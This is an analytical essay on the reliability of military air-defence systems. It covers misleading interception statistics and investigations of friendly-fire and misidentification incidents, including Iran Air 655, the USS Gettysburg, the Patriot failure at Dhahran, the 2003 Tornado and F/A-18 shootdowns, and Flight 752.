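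Counting every missile that did not hit its target as an interception can overstate how well the defence performed. In April 2024, roughly 60 of Iran's 120 missiles failed on their own and nine hit Israel, so the defence stopped about 51. That is 85 per cent of the missiles that did not fail, but only about 43 per cent of those launched. About 93 per cent of all the missiles did not hit Israel, and readers could easily mistake that figure for the interception rate.

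Binnie points out that after 10 March the Emirati ministry switched from reporting missiles "detected" to reporting missiles "engaged", and stopped separating interceptions from impacts. Its total had reached 433 by the end of the month, but outsiders could no longer calculate an interception rate.

### What the rates leave out

These rates exclude objects that posed no threat. The interception rate is therefore the same whether the software correctly identifies an airliner, never notices it, or labels it hostile and an officer cancels the shot.

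The 1991 records include a count of shots at wrong targets, which is rare. According to the House committee, at least 45 per cent of the 158 Patriots fired in the war, or about 71, were fired at debris or false targets. A success rate for the 44 Scuds leaves these shots out. Most of the debris came from Scuds that had broken up, so the mistakes don't imply that Patriot would have fired at aircraft equally often. But they show that a battery could repeatedly fire at the wrong object while its crew believed the defence was going well.

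Commanders affect interception records by keeping friendly aircraft away or, as with Patriot in 1991, by ordering batteries not to fire at aircraft. Published interception rates don't include the number of friendly flights within range, the orders in force or the share of shots fired in automatic mode. Without these, readers can't tell from the rates how much of a system's reliability came from its software and how much from its crew or the rules they operated under.

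### Interception rates and unintended engagements

A weapon's hit rate affects both its chance of stopping a threat and its chance of destroying a friendly aircraft. The chance of stopping a threat is the chance of firing at it times the chance of hitting it. The chance of destroying a friendly aircraft is the chance of wrongly firing at it times the chance of hitting it. Raising a battery's hit rate from 45 to 90 per cent therefore doubles its interception rate against the threats it fires at, but also doubles the expected friendly losses. If the battery wrongly fires at one friendly aircraft in 1,000, those losses rise from 0.45 to 0.9 aircraft per 1,000.

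A military can raise its interception rate by lowering the firing threshold, but this also leads to more shots at harmless tracks. Someone who saw only the interception rates would prefer the lower threshold.

A high interception rate is compatible with good identification, since a crew that trusts its interceptors may feel able to wait longer before firing, but it doesn't measure how good the identification is. The ballistic missile figures are especially weak evidence because these missiles usually fly very differently from aircraft. Success against drones is somewhat more relevant, since a slow drone can resemble a light aircraft on radar.

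A success rate for intercepting missiles would not include friendly fire, which can occur during a successful defence. In December 2024, while the US Navy was still shooting down Houthi weapons, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter. Patriot engaged friendly aircraft twice in 2003.

On the third day of the 2026 war, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026) attributes the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" and reports that all six crew members survived. However, *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites people familiar with the matter who said that at least one crewed Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. If so, the incident is evidence about how well a whole air defence force identifies aircraft,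 not about an automated weapon. The risk per flight is also unknown without the total number of friendly flights, since three losses would be 1 per cent of 300 flights but 0.01 per cent of 30,000.

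## Investigations of accidents at sea

After two mistaken shootdowns by Aegis cruisers, the US Navy compared in detail what the ships' computers recorded with what their crews believed. The computers of the USS Vincennes, which destroyed an Iranian airliner in 1988, held largely correct data, but the crew misread them. On the USS Gettysburg, which shot down an American fighter in 2024, the equipment that should have marked the jet as friendly was failing, and the sailors on watch didn't know it. A captain decided to fire in both cases. Three accidents with Phalanx guns between 1989 and 1996 involved less human judgement about what to hit.

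### The airliner that became an F-14

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The Airbus was on a scheduled flight to Dubai, running 27 minutes late and carrying 290 people. Seven minutes after takeoff, two missiles from the Vincennes destroyed it, killing everyone on board.

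Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team had tapes of the ship's computer data, which gave the aircraft's position, height, speed and IFF replies second by second. According to the tapes, the airliner climbed steadily inside its air corridor, but the crew reported an F-14 fighter diving towards the ship.

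The misidentification began with an IFF reply. Aircraft answer IFF queries in several modes, of which Mode III is open to all aircraft and Mode II is military. About three minutes after the airliner took off, the ship's identification supervisor saw a Mode II reply with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and announced an F-14. The airliner had not sent that reply. The supervisor was using a separate panel that queries a chosen area, which doesn't move with the selected aircraft. Fogarty concluded that the queried area had stayed near the airport for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft on the ground there could have answered, because layers in the atmosphere were carrying radio signals unusually far that day.

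Aegis's main computer, which matches IFF replies to tracks, held only the airliner's Mode III code throughout. But after a momentary reading on one operator's panel, another operator labeled the track "F-14" on the large screens that the captain and his officers watched, and the label stayed there.

The same screens showed each aircraft's position, course and speed, but not its height. To find the height, an operator had to read a number on a small console display, and then compare it with an earlier number to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The tapes and the crew's memories differ widely:

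| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Height on the tapes (feet) | Heights that crew members remembered (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 11,000 and 7,700 |
| 10 | 12,950 | 10,000 and 7,800 |

The altitudes remembered from early on are too high and most of the later ones are too low, so together they describe a dive when the aircraft was climbing steadily. Some of the low figures may be from after the missile was fired. Fogarty found that the 7,800 feet one supervisor remembered was the height of the wreck as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit. Several others gave the same figure.

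However, at least one sailor, the tactical information coordinator, who passed air reports to the officers, seems to have reported a descent before the captain fired. General George Crist, then head of US Central Command, wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry that the sailor had reported a loss of 1,000 feet per mile. Fogarty suggested that the sailor might have confused range with altitude, which fits the numbers well. If someone reads range as thousands of feet, an aircraft approaching from 11 miles to 10 and then 9 seems to lose exactly 1,000 feet per mile. The sailor remembered 11,000 feet at 15 miles, which was correct, then no change until 11 miles, then 10,000 feet at 10 miles. If he began reading the range by mistake at 11 miles, it would have matched the last altitude he had seen.

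A change of track number may have added to the confusion. The Vincennes first assigned the airliner track number 4474. The frigate USS Sides, which shared tracks with the Vincennes over a data link, used 4131, and Aegis merged the two tracks under that number. *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding's study of software and military accidents, cites research by Kristen Ann Dotterway suggesting that 4474 then passed to an American aircraft over the Gulf of Oman. Aegis gave no alert, so a crew member who asked about 4474 could have received an answer about the wrong aircraft.

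Fogarty rejected a track-number mix-up because 4131 never belonged to two aircraft at once. But an operator could still have used the airliner's old number, 4474. His timeline shows that about two minutes before the shot, one operator selected 4474 for five seconds and got data on an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the airliner flying at 445 and 450 knots, although the tapes show no more than about 385. A mix-up therefore explains the reported speed better than the reported dive.

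### Whether correct readings would have saved the airliner

Captain Will Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell from the desks. Rogers heard reports that the approaching aircraft was an F-14 that was descending, speeding up and ignoring warnings. It was an airliner, and it was climbing. The warnings didn't make clear which aircraft they were for, and the airliner's pilot, busy with the climb, probably wasn't listening to the emergency frequency. One officer said "possible" commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. He had intended to fire at 20 miles but waited until the aircraft was about 10 miles away.

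The captain of the Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, judged the same aircraft harmless after considering its course, its lack of radar emissions and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. Some of his crew had recognised it as an airliner. This is good evidence that a crew could judge the situation correctly at the time, but the Sides had an easier task because it wasn't in a gunfight and the aircraft wasn't heading towards it.

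The officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crist thought the final report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have decided the outcome. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the ship would have faced an unidentified aircraft from a military airfield that was coming straight at it and not answering, so a crew with perfect readings might well have fired too.

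People often argue from this case that the machine had the right data and the humans got it wrong, so perhaps the machine should do more. Fogarty gave the argument some support, since he thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's computers. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported at the time that the inquiry blamed the operators rather than Aegis.

Aegis had measured the aircraft correctly but had not identified it. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to recognise types of aircraft. If the ship had been set to fire automatically, the result would have depended on rules written by the same crew, who feared an Iranian attack. A rule that required a descending target would have spared the airliner, but a rule to engage any unidentified aircraft that came within 20 miles would have destroyed it sooner than Rogers did, because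 he hesitated.

The case for automating the displays is much stronger. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing height on the large screens and making the IFF query follow the selected aircraft. Crowe suggested a simple label, "ascending" or "descending". Any of these changes could have exposed one of the crew's mistakes without giving the computer more control over the missiles.

### Phalanx in the wrong surroundings

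Less is public about the Phalanx accidents, so it is harder to tell faults in the gun from mistakes by its crews. According to the usual accounts, however, none of the three began with a breakdown.

In October 1989 the USS El Paso, an amphibious cargo ship, fired its Phalanx gun at a target drone during an exercise off the American east coast. The gun hit the drone, then fired at it again as it fell. Some rounds struck the bridge of the USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer and wounding a sailor. The gun apparently worked as its designers intended, firing at an approaching object until it was no longer a threat. The crew had not foreseen that the falling drone would draw the gun's aim across a friendly ship.

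The next accident happened in combat in February 1991, during the Gulf War, when Iraq fired an anti-ship missile towards the battleship USS Missouri. The Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of metal-coated fibres that produces false radar echoes. The frigate USS Jarrett, two or three miles away, had its Phalanx gun in automatic mode, and it fired at the chaff. Four rounds hit the Missouri, though nobody was seriously hurt. Again there is no sign of a breakdown, but the software wrongly classified a decoy as a threat, which is a failure of decision reliability rather than equipment reliability. Launching chaff and switching Phalanx to automatic were both sensible precautions against a missile and were dangerous only in combination.

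In June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yugiri was firing its Phalanx gun in an exercise near Hawaii. An American A-6 attack aircraft was towing the target on a long cable, and the gun shot down the A-6 instead. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators reportedly found that an officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was out of range. If so, the error was in the order, and the gun worked as designed, since it has no system for identifying friendly aircraft and the A-6 was a valid target by its rules.

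A count of mechanical failures would miss all three accidents. We also can't calculate an accident rate from them, because there is no public count of the hours that Phalanx guns have spent in automatic mode near friendly ships and aircraft. Crews have a simple way to reduce the risk, which is to turn on "hold fire". According to the U.S. Department of Defense inquiry, the one working Phalanx on the Vincennes was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on the day the ship shot down the airliner. This safeguard works only if the crew notices that something friendly is near and remembers to release the gun when a missile comes.

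### The Gettysburg and the returning jets

In December 2024 the Gettysburg directed air defence for the strike group of the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Gettysburg had the latest version of Aegis, according to American Homefront Project (2025). On the night of 21 December, the group launched its first strikes on the Houthis in Yemen, who answered with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. In the early hours of 22 December, as American jets returned to the carrier, the Gettysburg identified one of them as a cruise missile and fired a Standard Missile at it.

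The Navy released its 152-page investigation in December 2025. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* uses it to describe both attacks. The two aviators in the first jet saw a missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. About a minute later, the crew of a second F/A-18 saw another missile turn towards them. They accelerated, and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them after its motor had burned out. According to Air Force Times, the Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

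IFF and Link 16, a radio network over which ships and aircraft share their positions and identities, should have marked the jets as friendly, but both had been unreliable for weeks. The ship's IFF sometimes displayed old replies or failed to match replies with the tracks it received from other ships and aircraft. Link 16 repeatedly dropped out. On the evening of the accident it was down for about three hours and came back roughly two hours before the shots.

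The ship's other sources of information were also weak that night. Its helicopter was landing, so the crew had reduced the coverage of the main radar until shortly before the shots. An E-2D, a radar surveillance aircraft, was having trouble with its radar. If everything had been working, the crew might have noticed a mistake in one source by comparing it with the others.

The sailors on watch didn't know that the IFF was faulty. The Washington Times (2025) reports that they had come on shift while the jets were returning, and that the jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts. Not knowing about the fault may have mattered as much as the fault itself. Suppose that nine friendly jets approach the group for every missile, and that missiles never give a friendly reply. If IFF fails to identify only 1 per cent of the jets, a track without a friendly reply is a missile 92 per cent of the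 time. If it fails to identify half of them, such a track is a missile only 18 per cent of the time. Sailors who wrongly think that IFF is working will then assume that the track is probably a missile when it is probably a friendly jet.

They had other reasons to expect a missile. Observers on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Commanders had reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the group against the Houthi response. This surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, so much that he called his superiors to voice concern. The carrier's air wing had prepared an air defence briefing for the night, but not every unit had received it, and the air defence commander had not fully approved it. Even so, according to The Washington Times, the investigation found that the watch should have recognised the jets as friendly from "multiple data points".

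The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group it was defending on only seven of the 45 days before the accident. It had been in the Red Sea for about three days and took no part in planning the strikes. Earlier, the group had trained together at sea for just two days. A strike group official told investigators that the group had to move from one exercise to the next without a chance to fix what hadn't worked.

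After the first shot, other people were slow to intervene. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, and a lawyer on the group's staff noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown an enemy missile. But according to the investigation, the battle watch captain, who was supervising the watch, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Both launches were within about a minute, so even a faster order might have come too late. The delay was still dangerous because the ship had targeted a third jet and could have fired again.

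The investigators treated the shots as Hodges's decision and called it "neither responsible nor prudent". He based it on an identity picture that machines had built from radar, IFF and Link 16. Requiring human consent gave little protection, because the captain had the same incomplete picture as everyone else in the room. Automatic firing might not have helped either, since a jet coming in to land on a carrier flies low towards the ships the cruiser is protecting, much as a missile does.

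The two missile launches should not count as independent errors, because once the watch believed that no friendly aircraft were in the air and that IFF was working, every returning jet was likely to look like a threat. Scharre warns that an autonomous weapon could repeat a mistake until someone stops it. To some extent, the same is therefore true of a weapon with a human in charge.

The IFF fault extended beyond the Gettysburg. According to The War Zone, an officer told reporters that the problem with how IFF worked with other systems was "across the board", and that the Navy and its contractors were correcting the software. By then the Navy had sent more than 30 surface warships into the fighting in the region. Since the accident, it has spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. The public DOT&E reports on Aegis give no rate of identification errors, so an outsider could not have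 learned from them how often friendly aircraft appeared as unknown.

### Bad software or bad command

The Navy's public account of the Gettysburg accident is mostly about training and teamwork. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little integrated training, a lack of "forceful backup" (sailors speaking up when something seems wrong) on the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion in the group. It doesn't mention IFF, Link 16 or software. Officials repeatedly stressed that the accident was preventable despite the pressure of combat, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

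In *Machine Failing*, written before the Gettysburg accident, Ding argues that such accounts start too late. He traces accidents to choices contractors and procurement officials made years earlier. Developers of military software have typically followed a "waterfall" process, in which they settle the requirements, then design, build and test the system in sequence. The sailors who will use it have little say until the final tests, when changes are expensive.

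His best evidence comes from the design of Aegis. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that developed it, had used earlier systems on ships in the Vietnam War. In the 1970s he argued for an indicator that would show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, and recalls "literally screaming" at his boss about it. The Vincennes had no such indicator. Jaffe also remembers that RCA sent the Navy its written requirements for review and got only one meeting of a few hours in response. This is one engineer's recollection, but Crowe recommended the same feature after the Vincennes shot down the airliner.

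Ding also cites an audit of Aegis testing that the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) published three weeks after the shootdown. The auditors conducted their interviews before the shootdown, so hindsight could not have shaped what people told them. They found that test crews could roughly predict the direction, timing and type of threats. Such tests could hardly show how a crew would read the display when an ambiguous aircraft appeared during a gunfight.

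He objects that the Vincennes report mentions Rogers more than 70 times and never mentions RCA. This is a fair criticism of how the inquiry assigned responsibility. Fogarty and Crowe did identify weaknesses in the displays and ask the Navy to look at them, but they did not ask why the displays had those weaknesses.

Ding's theory explains less well why an accident happens on one ship and not another. Other Aegis cruisers had similar displays in 1988 but did not shoot down airliners. In 2024 the IFF fault existed across the fleet, yet the Gettysburg is the only ship known to have shot down a friendly jet in that campaign. It had spent little time with the group and its watch team was uninformed, which helps explain the difference. Ding studies three sets of accidents and one success, the software that helped the US Air Force manage the 2021 Kabul airlift. Its developers had improved it in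 short cycles with users. To show that waterfall development makes accidents more likely, Ding would also need to count the systems developed that way that had no accidents.

The Gettysburg investigation nonetheless supports him more than the Navy's summary of it suggests. According to The War Zone, a working IFF would have correctly identified the jets, and that would not have required cohesion. Repairing the software also protects every ship that receives the update, while better training has to succeed separately with each crew. But the public record doesn't show how developers introduced the fault or whether a waterfall process was to blame. Navy officers also praised the Navy's contractors for correcting Aegis software quickly over the previous two years. If that is accurate, at least some faults are no longer too expensive to fix once a system is in service.

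Crews still need training to deal with faults that nobody has fixed yet. Bode and Watts, who argue that air defence crews are unintentionally "set up to fail", propose three conditions for meaningful human control. Operators must understand how the system works, including its known weaknesses, understand the situation around them, and be able to question the system's choice of target. The Gettysburg's watch failed the first condition because nobody had told them about the IFF fault, and the second because they thought the jets had landed. A short briefing at the shift change could have helped with both, without a software change. The Navy has since started 15 initiatives to improve combat training.

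Neither the programmers nor the watch decided to make a ship in this condition responsible for the group's air defence. Its IFF and Link 16 problems had gone on for weeks, and the strike group had left the IFF failures essentially unaddressed, according to Air Force Times. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted in his endorsement of the investigation that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" from the state of the equipment and the group's lack of proficiency. Hodges left the ship about a month after the accident, but this is weak evidence of where the Navy placed the blame, because he had completed a standard two-year tour and the Navy has withheld the disciplinary findings.

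## Investigations of failures in land-based air defence

The Gettysburg's crew fired at friendly jets partly because they trusted equipment that was failing. Crews on land have made similar mistakes, but investigators also found weapons working as intended in settings their designers had not planned for. In 1991 a Patriot battery that had been running too long failed to fire at a Scud, and in 2003 Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft.

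### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud hit a barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 American soldiers. The attack also wounded 97 people and killed more Americans than any other in the war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The Patriot battery guarding the nearby air base did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to an arithmetic error, which the auditors confirmed by examining the program code.

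Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second from the moment it was switched on, and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. But 0.1 has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer had only 24 bits to store it. The computer scientist Robert Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that the stored value was too small by one part in 2²⁰, or about a millionth. The computer therefore lost about 0.000000095 seconds in every tenth of a second. In 100 hours there are 3.6 million tenths, so the total error was

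3,600,000 × 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.34 seconds.

Patriot used these times to calculate where its radar should search. When it detected an object that resembled a Scud, it predicted the object's next position from its speed and the time since the last detection. It then searched only a small region around that position, called the range gate. An error in the time moved the gate away from the missile.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error | Shift for a Scud | Shift for an aircraft at Mach 2 |
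|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 s | 7 m | 2 m |
| 8 | 0.027 s | 55 m | 18 m |
| 20 | 0.069 s | 137 m | 46 m |
| 48 | 0.165 s | 330 m | 110 m |
| 100 | 0.343 s | 687 m | 230 m |

The Scud figures are GAO's. The last column applies the same errors to an aircraft at 670 metres per second, about the fastest target in Patriot's original design. Patriot lost a Scud once the gate had shifted by half its width, which happened after about 20 hours of running. With a gate of the same size, it could have run for about 60 hours before losing the aircraft.

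Skeel noticed that rounding alone could not explain the failure. To predict a position, the software needs only the time between two radar pulses, so if both pulse times are short by the same fraction, the errors almost cancel. For pulses one second apart, the remaining error is less than a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels about 2 millimetres. But when programmers adapted Patriot to fast missiles, they added a more accurate way of converting the time to only some of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The software then subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, which left the full error of 0.34 seconds.

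The way the battery was used contributed to the failure as much as the software did. Patriot's designers expected it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles, and to move after a few hours so that the enemy couldn't find it. In Saudi Arabia, batteries stayed in one place, and the one that failed had been running for more than 100 hours. Testers could have run a thousand eight-hour trials without this fault causing a miss.

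On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the gate shifted by 20 per cent of its width in eight hours. Since the shift grows steadily, it would reach the critical 50 per cent after 20 hours, but Army officials did not make that calculation. They assumed that other users didn't run Patriot for so long. They corrected the software, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Restarting the computer every few hours would have avoided the problem, and a restart took at most 90 seconds.

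Human supervision offers little protection against this kind of failure. An operator can veto a shot that the software proposes, but here the software proposed none. Even correct tracking might not have saved the soldiers, because Patriot seems to have stopped few Scuds.

### The Tornado

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general role against aircraft, but crews could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery's software had labelled the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile.

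The British board of inquiry found eight contributory factors, which the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises. One was how the software defined an anti-radiation missile. Patriot classified objects by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles worldwide, rather than the threat from Iraq. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent towards its base.

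A reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented the misclassification. The ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 before the flight, but the board found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit didn't display. The crew had no reason to use the procedures for returning without IFF. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used. The board thought this made the accident more likely, although a power failure might have disabled Mode 1 too.

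The battery was isolated because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. It could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so its crew had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic. The board suspected that this isolation also made it harder to obtain the Mode 1 codes. The planners of the Tornado's return route had not taken the positions of the Patriot batteries into account.

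According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew had about a minute to decide. They fired early, as the Army had trained them to do, and the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited for its flight path to change. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the decision time at less than 10 seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, but the difference affects the remedy. A better-trained crew could do a lot with a minute, but if the crew had only 10 seconds, the Tornado's safety would have depended much more on the software, the IFF and the route.

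In The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), Theodore Postol, one of the physicists who analysed the 1991 videos, criticised the official account. He inferred from the British report that the battery's data recorder had been off. If so, investigators had to rely on the crew's account of what they saw and whether they had queried the Tornado properly. He also asked how software could classify a subsonic aircraft as a supersonic missile. In one minute the Tornado would cover about 15 kilometres, while an American HARM anti-radiation missile would cover more than 35. The software's broad classification criteria partly answer his question, but the Ministry of Defence published no speed limits for them.

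Postol added that HARM was the only anti-radiation missile in the region. If he was right, every track that Patriot labelled as an anti-radiation missile was either friendly or false, and the best rule for the crews would have been never to fire at such tracks.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders left batteries in automatic mode but ordered their launchers put on standby so that each target could be checked again before a launch. On 2 April Patriots nevertheless shot down an American F/A-18 returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

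In Hawley's account, radar interference had created a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor used its own seeker for the final approach and, with no missile to find, hit White's jet, which was nearby.

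The official summary by US Central Command, which ran the war, differs. According to excerpts in the news report *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two batteries had reported an incoming Iraqi missile, and the headquarters staff "had to quickly launch" an interceptor. This suggests that the launch was intentional. The summary does not explain the misidentification, although it took more than 20 months to appear (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*).

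Hawley's version is more detailed, and his team had read the inquiry documents, but the public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. A deliberate launch would mean that the people in charge had bad information, while an accidental one would mean that commanders had tried to add a human decision with a control that did something else. The second report of a missile may also have added little evidence, because two batteries that suffer the same interference can make the same mistake.

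An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered this unfair and thought the board was judging with hindsight.

The US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, then barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft in that campaign. But a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a crew to ask permission, so the order also removed much of the protection Patriot was meant to provide. There were no further missile attacks, so the policy was never tested.

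### Eighteen per cent and a "substantial success"

Two of Patriot's 11 engagements (18 per cent) were against friendly aircraft, a rate that Hawley's 2007 report for the Army Research Laboratory calls unacceptable. But the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". Patriots had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Other sensors confirmed eight interceptions, the ninth was probable, and none of the missiles caused damage.

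These judgements are compatible because the Board counted missed engagements and Hawley counted unintended ones. The Board's evidence is much better than the Army's was in 1991. But the Iraqi missiles of 2003 were in some ways easier targets than the Scuds, because they were slower and didn't break up in flight.

By the Board's figures, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the 18 per cent corresponds to Patriot shooting down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. But there were only nine real missiles, so mistaking even one sortie in 1,000 for a missile would have produced 41 false ones.

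There were probably other misidentifications besides the two shootdowns. Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a Patriot unit, described screens showing missiles that didn't exist and friendly aircraft labelled as missiles. The Register quotes his account of a manufacturer's representative once running into a command post shouting, "Don't shoot!" Two days after the Tornado was lost, an American F-16 pilot was alerted that a radar was targeting his aircraft. He fired at a Patriot battery, believing it was Iraqi.

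The Board found three main shortcomings. Mode 4 of IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air defence units shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation also suited heavy missile attacks better than a month with nine missiles and thousands of friendly flights. The Board wanted more operator control and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

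A spokesman for Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, told SpaceNews that the Board had confirmed the system worked as designed. That is consistent with the Board's criticism, which was largely that the design didn't suit the war. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, thought operators could contribute more without slowing decisions much. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, feared that big changes in planning could slow future operations. He estimated that Patriot had probably saved hundreds of lives. That seems high for conventional warheads, because nine strikes as deadly as Dhahran would have killed about 250 people, and Dhahran was by far the worst American loss to a Scud in 1991.

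### What an operator adds

Hawley argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". By this standard, a weapon classified as operator-supervised is effectively autonomous if its operator stops none of its mistakes. Hawley complains that officials thought having "a warm body" at the console satisfied the requirement for human control.

The Tornado case fits this description fairly well. The missile crew could have waited, but they accepted the software's label and followed their drill. The F/A-18 case fits it less well, because people did try to control the launch. According to Hawley, they failed because they didn't know or remember how the weapon would respond.

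Hawley's best evidence comes from before the war. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully correct the problem, and crews did not learn about it in training. The Army assumed operators would compensate for the software's errors but never tested whether they could. After 1991 it had also reduced its crews' training and experience.

Better training alone might not have saved the Tornado, since it would not have supplied the missing codes or communications, and Hawley does not claim that training would have been enough. He traces the crews' mistakes to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. He also warns that operators who intervene too much could let missiles through in a large attack.

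### Flight 752

An operator who makes the firing decision can also misidentify an aircraft. On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defence crews were expecting retaliation. Bode and Watts examine the case alongside the Patriot shootdowns and Iran Air Flight 655.

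The unit was using Tor, a Russian-made short-range missile system that can detect and track aircraft automatically. In Iran's account, however, an operator judged the target hostile and fired. Iran's civil aviation authority reported in 2021 that the crew had not properly realigned the launcher after moving it, which left its bearings wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner leaving the airport could therefore appear to come from a direction where the crew expected none. The operator reportedly fired without permission after failing to reach the command centre.

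This account comes from Iran, whose forces fired the missiles, and Ukraine and Canada rejected it as inadequate. A Canadian government team found no evidence that the attack was premeditated but criticised Iran for leaving its airspace open to airliners during the alert.

If Iran's account is broadly right, this case resembles the Tornado shootdown. In both, a crew with poor communications expected a missile, had misleading information and fired quickly. More automation would not necessarily have helped, because software would have used the same wrong bearings. However, a misaligned launcher still measures height and speed correctly, so a rule based on those might have prevented it from firing at a climbing airliner.

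### Setting, equipment and crews

Most of these failures had several causes, and the categories overlap.

| Failure | Change of setting | Equipment and software | Crew and command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhahran, 1991 | Days of continuous running, faster targets | Clock error that a partial update made worse | Vague warning about long running times |
| Tornado, 2003 | Few missiles among many friendly aircraft | Overly broad criteria, IFF fault, missing communications | Early shot, unloaded codes, poor route planning |
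| F/A-18, 2003 | The same crowded sky | False missile track, if Hawley is right | Launchers made ready in automatic mode |
| Flight 752, 2020 | New launcher position, airliners flying during an alert | No breakdown in Iran's account | Misaligned launcher, shot without permission |

The equipment faults were fairly ordinary. If IFF failed unnoticed on one sortie in 1,000, about 41 of the 41,000 sorties in 2003 would have flown without it. A weapon that treats the lack of a reply as a sign of hostility has to handle such aircraft regularly. The Patriot crews' errors were also predictable, since the crew that shot down the Tornado followed its training and the crew that shot down the F/A-18 was working under an improvised procedure.

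Changes in operating conditions are harder to guard against because they can make a previously harmless feature dangerous. The clock error mattered little when batteries moved every few hours, and broad criteria for classifying targets as missiles made more sense when commanders expected a mass attack. Years of successful use under those conditions would not have exposed either problem.

But a crowded sky doesn't explain why one battery shot down a Tornado when about 60 Patriot units were deployed. That battery also lacked communications and codes, and the aircraft's IFF had failed. A shared cause can make such an apparently freakish accident likely. Suppose, purely for illustration, that missing communications, missing codes, failed IFF and a missile-like descent each occur on one sortie in 20. If they are independent, all four coincide once in 160,000 sorties. If missing communications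 always mean missing codes, they coincide once in 8,000, or about five times in 41,000 sorties.

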